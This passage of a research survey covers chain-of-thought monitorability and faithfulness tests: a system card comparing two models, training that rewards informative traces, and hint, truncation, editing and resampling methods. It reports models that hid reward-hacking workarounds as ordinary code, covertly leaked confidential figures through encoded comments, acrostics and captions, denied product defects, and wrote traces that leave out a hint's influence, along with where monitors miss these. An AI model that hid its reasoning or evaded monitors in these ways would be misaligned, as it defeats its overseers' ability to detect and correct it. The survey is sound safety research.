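*Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors given the traces did better than monitors given only the model's actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor. A trace doesn't have to be complete to be monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the trace.

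OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower on these evaluations than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the monitor. When the monitor saw only traces, Astra scored lower at most trace lengths, although the gap narrowed as traces got longer. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty.

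OpenAI attributes most of the gap to these short traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. This fits Astra's high no-trace accuracy, since a model that can do more without writing has less need to write. Comparing the models at equal trace length makes Astra look better, but it requires running Astra at a higher effort setting than Sol. Someone who runs both at medium effort will get the shorter traces and the larger gap.

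In two environments, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when their traces were equally long, so length does not fully explain the difference. In one, a patient's opinion added to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared independent of that opinion, much like those in traces shaped by the professor's hint in *Thought Branches*. The other used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Astra's traces tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's more often described it as bypassing the constraint.

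Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers to the health questions more often cited the patient's opinion. In another environment, where both models secretly leaked confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments in a web page, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. A higher score can therefore mean that a model is more open or that it is worse at hiding something.

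### Rewarding informative traces

Developers might be able to train models to write more informative traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The model writes several traces for a question, each followed by an output. For trace Cᵢ and its output Aᵢ:

reward = [ ln p(Aᵢ | Q, Cᵢ) − ln( average of p(Aᵢ | Q, Cₖ) over all the traces Cₖ ) ] ÷ length of Aᵢ

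If there are two traces, and the one-word output "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the reward for its own trace is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.59, where 0.5 is the average of the two probabilities. The reward requires no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model gets no feedback from a monitor that it could learn to fool.

The researchers cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of traces gets no extra reward, which focuses training on the rest. They also penalise the model if its outputs after a given trace drift too far from those it gave before training. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by developing a private code in which ordinary phrases stand for particular outputs.

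The method was tested on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose traces had been compressed by a reward for short responses. A language model rated how complete and legible the traces were on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On contest mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Rewarding longer traces also worked fairly well here.

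The other two models were actively deceptive. A small Qwen model had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests without solving the task, and to keep this out of its traces. A version of GPT-OSS-120B, playing a customer-support agent, had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and to reveal less about this in its traces. The table shows how often each model misbehaved and how much of the misbehaviour a monitor detected from the traces.

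| Model | Training | Misbehaviour | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Coding | reward for informative traces | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Coding | reward for length | 64.4% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer support | reward for informative traces | 24.5% | 93.1% |
| Customer support | reward for length | 15.8% | 38.8% |

For these models, length can't explain the gain in detection. The support model trained for length denied fewer defects, but mainly because it refused to answer in 67% of cases. The coding monitor is still far from a reliable safeguard, since it missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

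### Informative without being more causal

The reward measures how much more likely an output is after its own trace than after other traces for the same question. A model can hardly raise this reward without making its output depend more on the text of the trace, so in that narrow sense the training makes traces more causal.

The reasoning in the trace may still have no effect on the output. A model can most easily earn the reward by stating the answer in its trace and then copying it. To check for this, Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied answers they could find, and the monitors did almost as well without them. This is good evidence that the monitors didn't rely on copied answers, but the model may still have relied on them. A model could also pick one of several acceptable outputs at random early in its trace and then follow that choice, in which case the trace would be highly informative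 about the output but explain very little.

The best evidence of a causal change comes from the coding model. After training, the share of programs that really solved the task rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. When the original and retrained versions wrote programs from each other's traces, the new traces accounted for most of this gain. It made little difference which version wrote the program after a given trace, so the improvement came mainly through the text. Cutting traces short also changed the outcome more after training than before, for both the coding and the support model.

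Evidence from models with undamaged traces is much weaker. Anwar and colleagues counted consequential passages with a method adapted from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. On ethical dilemmas with a hint, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 24% before training to 32% after. But the traces more than doubled in length, and consequential passages made up a smaller part of them. The 95% intervals before and after training overlap in every comparison, so these changes could be due to chance.

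After training, monitors could better predict from the trace whether the model's responses to three sets of harmful requests would be safe. The model less often wrote a plan to comply and then gave a safe answer, so the traces matched the answers better and were more useful to monitors. Truncation showed no increase in how much the answers depended on the traces.

Fu and colleagues train models more directly for intervention evaluations by teaching them to describe how a hint or other added information affected their answer. Scores based on the upper and lower bounds generally both rose, but for Qwen3.5-4B on one set of logic problems, the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22.

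One possible reason is that training made the hint less effective. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 48% of the hinted choices and R was 0.6, so the bounds were 13% and 80%. If R fell to 0.5 and the monitor still flagged 48%, the bounds would be 0% and 96%. The standard score would improve even though the traces were no more revealing.

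## Where the methods agree and where they clash

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly without a trace and 95% with one. Suppose also that when an experimenter replaces its trace with a wrong one, the model gives the wrong trace's answer 80% of the time.

Truncation would show little dependence on the trace. The model is right both with and without the trace on at least 85% of the questions (90 + 95 − 100), so removing the trace can change at most 15% of the answers. Editing would show a lot of dependence, since replacing the trace changes at least 75% of the answers.

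Both results are correct. Truncation compares the model's own trace with no trace, which measures how much the model needs the text. Editing compares that trace with a contradictory one, which measures how much text can change the answer. The car-park driving model is a real example, since it hardly needed its trace but followed a false one.

Calling both results "faithfulness" causes confusion. *CASE* (2026), for example, reports one faithfulness score based on replacing the trace with filler and another based on altering the reasoning. The invented model would probably score low on the filler test and high on the alteration test.

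### Needing the text and following it

Yu and colleagues' definitions of necessity and sufficiency make the difference precise. Let y be the correct answer and A(S) the answer the model would give with trace S. S′ is the same trace with one step corrupted and everything after that step written afresh. Slightly simplified, Yu and colleagues define:

- probability of sufficiency: PS = P( A(S) = y | the answer was wrong with a different trace or none )
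- probability of necessity: PN = P( A(S′) ≠ y | the answer was y with trace S )
- probability of both: PNS = P( A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y )

The same formulas apply to a whole trace if S′ is empty. The invented model answers 95% of the questions correctly with its trace, and between 5% and 10% of all questions are ones it would get right with the trace but wrong without it. The trace's probability of necessity is therefore between 5% and 11%. The model gets only 10% of the questions wrong without a trace, so the probability of sufficiency is higher, between 50% and 100%. For the wrong trace and its wrong answer, the probability of sufficiency is between 78% and 89%.

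Tests that delete text measure necessity, and tests that insert text measure sufficiency, so they need not give the same number. This explains several of the clashes in earlier experiments. Planted mistakes had a larger effect than truncation on all eight of Lanham and colleagues' tasks, as expected if the model can do without the text but uses it when it is there. The redundant checks that Zhao and colleagues studied are not necessary, but they can be sufficient when the earlier steps are wrong. Macar and colleagues moved a biased opening to a prompt without the hint, which showed that the text was sufficient to raise the rate of the wrong answer, but not that the model needed it.

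A planted error is harder to classify because it removes a correct step and adds a false one. If the experimenter counts any changed answer, the result mixes the necessity of the correct step with the sufficiency of the false one. To isolate the sufficiency of the false step, the experimenter can count only the cases where the model gives the wrong answer that the error implies.

Yu and colleagues define a step's necessity by replacing the step with a corrupted one, but in practice they delete it and have a model write a different continuation, which is closer to resampling. As with resampling, a low score is ambiguous because the model may need the step but be able to replace it easily.

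They also prove that if a trace always leads to the right answer, the probability of both simplifies to:

PNS = 1 − P( A(S′) = y )

They estimate this from rollouts, as one minus the average score a second model gives the new continuations. But they treat a trace as fully sufficient once it has produced the right answer, which may have been luck. Suppose a trace leads to the right answer 60% of the time, both before and after the experimenter replaces a step. If the second model scores correct continuations 1 and all others 0, the estimate is 40%, although replacing the step made no difference on average.

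### Traces that leave out a hint

Necessity and sufficiency cannot settle every disagreement, because some tests measure what a trace discloses and not what it does. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava compared the best-known test of this kind with others on the same traces. The hint-based test works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
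2. Ask it again with a hint in favour of a different option, chosen at random.
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the trace as faithful if it mentions the hint and as unfaithful if it does not.

The study used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, and black squares that marked the right options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. It tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. At least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful in every combination, and nearly all did with the metadata and black-square hints.

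Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the traces that had failed. They replaced each trace with three dots and checked whether the model still chose the hinted option. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, reaching 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-squares hint. The traces whose answers changed were faithful by this measure. They also applied Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test passed, whatever the hint or task, and the results for Llama-3-8B were similar with one exception. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with more passes on the dots test and fewer on unlearning.

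These percentages come from almost entirely different traces. A trace passes the dots test only if the answer changes without it, but the unlearning test requires the answer to stay the same without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the failed traces pass the dots test and half of the other 70% pass unlearning. Then 65% pass at least one test, but that figure is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears because it combines traces the answer depended on with traces it did not. The unlearning passes are also doubtful here, because a side effect of the training may be enough to reverse an answer that a hint has just changed.

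Two of the methods agreed about how the hints worked. Zaman and Srivastava measured direct and indirect effects and found that the metadata hint generally influenced the answer directly, while the black squares influenced it mostly through the trace. The dots test matched this in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Up to 72% of the failed traces passed with black squares, but almost none did with metadata, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

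### Leaving something out and misreporting it

Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test, arguing that a trace that omits the hint is incomplete, not false. A trace would misreport the decision if it stated reasons that played no part in it. The test can also err in the other direction, because a trace may mention a hint that made no difference to the decision.

To support the argument, they sampled 128 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n of the answers switched to the hinted option and c of those mention the hint, then for each question:

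faithful@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

With the professor's hint, Gemma's average rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With metadata and black squares, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions reflect only incompleteness, since the model mentions the hint if it gets enough attempts. They also argue that random mentions would not produce such a steady rise.

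That last point seems wrong, because the measure can never fall as k grows. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. With a 0.2% chance per trace, it would be 3%, and the curve would look flat. The measure therefore adds little to the rate of mentions per trace.

Hint tests keep only questions on which the answer switched when the hint appeared, so the hint is unlikely to be a minor factor. A defender of these tests can therefore accept that leaving something out differs from misreporting it, and still object when a trace omits the hint. The objection holds even if the trace passes another test. If replacing the trace with dots changes the answer, the trace carried the hint's influence without naming the hint, which may be worse for a monitor than a trace that had no effect on the answer.

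Zaman and Srivastava's results also make lack of space a less convincing explanation for leaving out the hint. They used the "logit lens", which translates a model's intermediate values into the words they most resemble, on traces that never mention the professor. Words from the hint still appeared in the lens's output, often near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however" and at the start of numbered steps. The model apparently had the hint available when it could have mentioned it.

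Some evidence also suggests that hint tests capture something people would recognise as unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise from a model's internal values when a hint had switched its answer, then tested them on traces that people had labelled. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen trace of one kind ranks above one of the other kind, so 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers trained on mathematics hints averaged 0.62 at separating honest from unfaithful errors, which is a small effect. Classifiers trained on traces that a model had been told to write to justify a given answer did no better than chance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, only classifiers trained on hints for logic questions worked.

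The weakest part of hint tests may be deciding whether a trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge this. When they checked its labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The false mentions and the missed ones largely cancel in the total. If these error rates are typical, the judge reported about 86% as many mentions as there were (0.31 ÷ 0.36), so a reported rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 23%. But the label on any single trace is unreliable. The comparison with other tests depends on those labels, so they repeated it using only traces without any of the hint's words, and their findings held.

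*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The overall share classified as faithful ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the classifiers differed by up to 43.4 points on a single type of hint. The ranking of models also changed with the classifier.

Some switches are also accidental. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Accidental switches should have been rarer in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, because their hints pointed to a random option and their models always chose the most likely token. Finding out how many there were would require repeated runs with and without the hint.

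### When an edit changes how the model works

A different objection applies to interventions in general. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that changing a trace can change the mechanism the experimenter wants to measure.

GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers in 256 traces with identical wording. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, writes 511 again and adds 30 to get 541, then writes 541 again and adds 5 to get 546, which it restates as the total. The first experiment changed one number in the trace and recorded the next result. For example, if the second 511 is changed to 611, a model that uses the edited number should write 641. Across five steps, the model followed the edit in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the edited figure about half the time.

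In the second experiment, the researchers let the model continue after the edit and labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the error, and in two it followed the error to a wrong answer. In six, it added an extra step that cancelled the error, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the other eight, it carried the error through the calculation but stated the correct sum.

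Kang and colleagues treat these last two groups, 14 cases in all, as justification of an answer the model had already worked out. Lanham and colleagues' scoring would count all 58 correct answers as signs of post-hoc reasoning, including the 44 open corrections. The numbers are rough because the 60 continuations came from only five addition problems.

The third and fourth experiments focused on the step that adds 30. The researchers replaced the activations at the edited number, one layer at a time, instead of replacing the text. The model mostly followed the edit when the replacement was between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original result when it was in earlier or later layers. They infer that early layers detect a problem and that the model then relies less on the edited number.

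To test this, they fixed the model's attention weights to those from other runs:

| Attention weights | Share of results that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| copied from 20 other problems with an edit | 14.7% |
| copied from 20 other problems without an edit | 73.3% |

The edit was the same in all three conditions, so its apparent importance depended on whether the model could redirect its attention. The second row is a good control because it shows that copying attention weights does not by itself make the model follow the edit. For this step, the experiment is strong evidence that an ordinary edit understates how much the model relies on the number without intervention.

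The effect is less general than the paper's title suggests. It was shown on one simple task and mostly in one model, and fixing the attention weights had different effects at different steps. At the first calculation, the model often produced stray numbers. At the first restatement of the sum, using weights from unedited problems made the model follow the edit less often.

An appendix also suggests a simple cause. The model seems to react to a disagreement between two copies of a number, not to the intervention itself. The number 511 appears twice in the trace. Changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4% of cases, changing only the second altered it in 21.1%, and changing both altered it in 100%. The final answer never followed an edit to only the last statement of the sum, but it followed an edit to the last two statements in 99.2% of cases. Experimenters can often avoid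 such disagreements by changing every copy, or by resampling so that the model writes its own replacement.

Editing a trace doesn't change the model's weights, and attention always depends on the text, so attending less to a contradictory number is part of the model's normal mechanism for handling contradictions. An edited trace therefore shows how the model handles contradictory text, not how it works in an unedited run. The 73.3% doesn't purely measure the unedited run either, because fixing the attention weights stops the model from comparing numbers as it normally would.

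### Testing the tests on known cases

When two tests disagree, the disagreement alone cannot show which one measures faithfulness, so researchers have created cases in which they know how the answer depends on the trace.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to reason badly in three different ways. One version received the answer in the prompt and wrote reasoning to justify it. Another encoded its reasoning with a fixed list of substitutions. The third wrote reasoning about an unrelated task, so any useful computation had to be internal. The researchers then measured how the answer's probability changed when they removed the trace, paraphrased it, or replaced it with an irrelevant one. For removal, the score is:

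necessity score = ( ln p(with trace) − ln p(without) ) ÷ −( ln p(with trace) + ln p(without) )

Each of the three tests detected the fault it was meant to detect. Removing the trace exposed the justifications, paraphrasing exposed the encoding, and irrelevant text exposed the internal computation. However, the signal from paraphrasing faded late in training on one task.

These were easy cases. Removing the trace from the model that justified given answers still left the answer in the prompt, so the model hardly needed anything else. The irrelevant text was exactly what the third version had learned to write. The score can also mislead when a model is nearly certain, because a fall in probability from 99% to 90% gives 0.83, while a fall from 90% to 10% gives only slightly more, 0.91.

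*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tries to create hidden dependence through the prompt, for instance by giving a model the answer it had already reached and saying that an expert agrees. The paper's scores changed as expected, but the model may not have relied on the expert's opinion, because it had already found the answer without it.

A consistency check and an intervention agreed closely in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which trained small transformers on arithmetic with a single written step and varied the amount of error in the training data. When the training steps were mostly correct, the models' steps matched their answers, and changing a step changed the answer. Once errors in the training steps passed a threshold, the models' steps often didn't match their answers, and changing a step had little effect on the answer. The two tests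 can measure almost the same thing in a setting this simple.

The tests did much worse when they had to tell apart two plausible explanations. In their experiments with edited facts, Zaman and Srivastava found that the filler test picked the faithful explanation in 82% of simple factual cases for Qwen2.5-7B but in only 28% for Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma result is so far below 50% that the test was systematically picking the wrong explanation. Results did not consistently improve with size in Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters.

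When the tests recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler score for Qwen fell from 82% to 0.8%, and the early-answering score fell from 75% to 3%. Most of these failures must be ties, because the answer usually stays the same whichever explanation the test disrupts, and a tie counts as a failure. Probabilities are therefore much more useful than changed answers for comparing two traces.

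*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) is the broadest check so far. It uses 13 tasks whose outputs reveal some of the intermediate steps the model must have computed, so the researchers could automatically label 3,066 traces from ten models. Most faithfulness tests were close to chance and did worse on longer traces. The best test for whole traces reached an AUROC of 0.70, and a different test did best on single steps, with 0.59. Neither worked reliably across settings, and both required a lot of computing.

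Human labels gave an even more awkward result for deletion tests. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares eleven detection methods with human judgements of individual traces. In these data, Angdembay and colleagues examined a score that deletes each of a trace's T steps in turn:

score = (1/T) × Σ | p(answer | full trace) − p(answer | trace without step i) |

The AUROC was 0.35, meaning that unfaithful traces usually scored higher than faithful ones, although a high score should indicate a faithful trace. Among correct answers, the average score was 0.23 for faithful traces and 0.41 for post-hoc ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a justification built around a fixed answer is more easily disrupted.

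The invented model with 90% no-trace accuracy is in this situation. A low score is a correct measure of necessity, but it doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. The human labels are uncertain too, because the annotators could see only the text and probably knew which answers were correct. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful reached 0.70, better than any of the tests that Angdembay and colleagues calculated from the traces. Only a language model that read the whole trace did better, at 0.78. On wrong answers alone, the language model's score fell to 0.68, and none of the calculated tests was detectably better than chance.

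### The methods side by side

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it answers | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | the trace stops early or is missing | the question and any text kept | Does the model need the rest of the text? | An unchanged answer means the model ignored its trace. |
| Filler | dots replace the trace | the question | Does the content matter, beyond the extra tokens? | If dots do not help, the model does no hidden computation. |
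| Planted error | one step, and usually the text after it | the question and earlier steps | Does the model follow a false step? | The result shows how the model reasons when nobody interferes. |
| Paraphrasing | the wording | the meaning, as far as possible | Does the exact wording carry useful information? | A pass rules out encoded reasoning. |
| Resampling | one sentence and everything after it | the question and earlier text | Does this sentence affect where the reasoning ends up? | A low score means the model did not need the step. |
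| Transplanting | the prompt | the opening of the trace | Can the text carry an influence by itself? | The hint caused everything that the text carries. |
| Disturbing activations | internal values | the weights and usually the text | Does the answer use information from this point? | A damaged answer proves normal use. |
| Unlearning | the weights | the question | Does the answer depend on knowledge that the trace states? | A pass means the written text caused the answer. |
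| Hint test | the prompt | the underlying question and the model | Does the trace disclose a known influence? | A trace that omits the hint did not affect the answer. |
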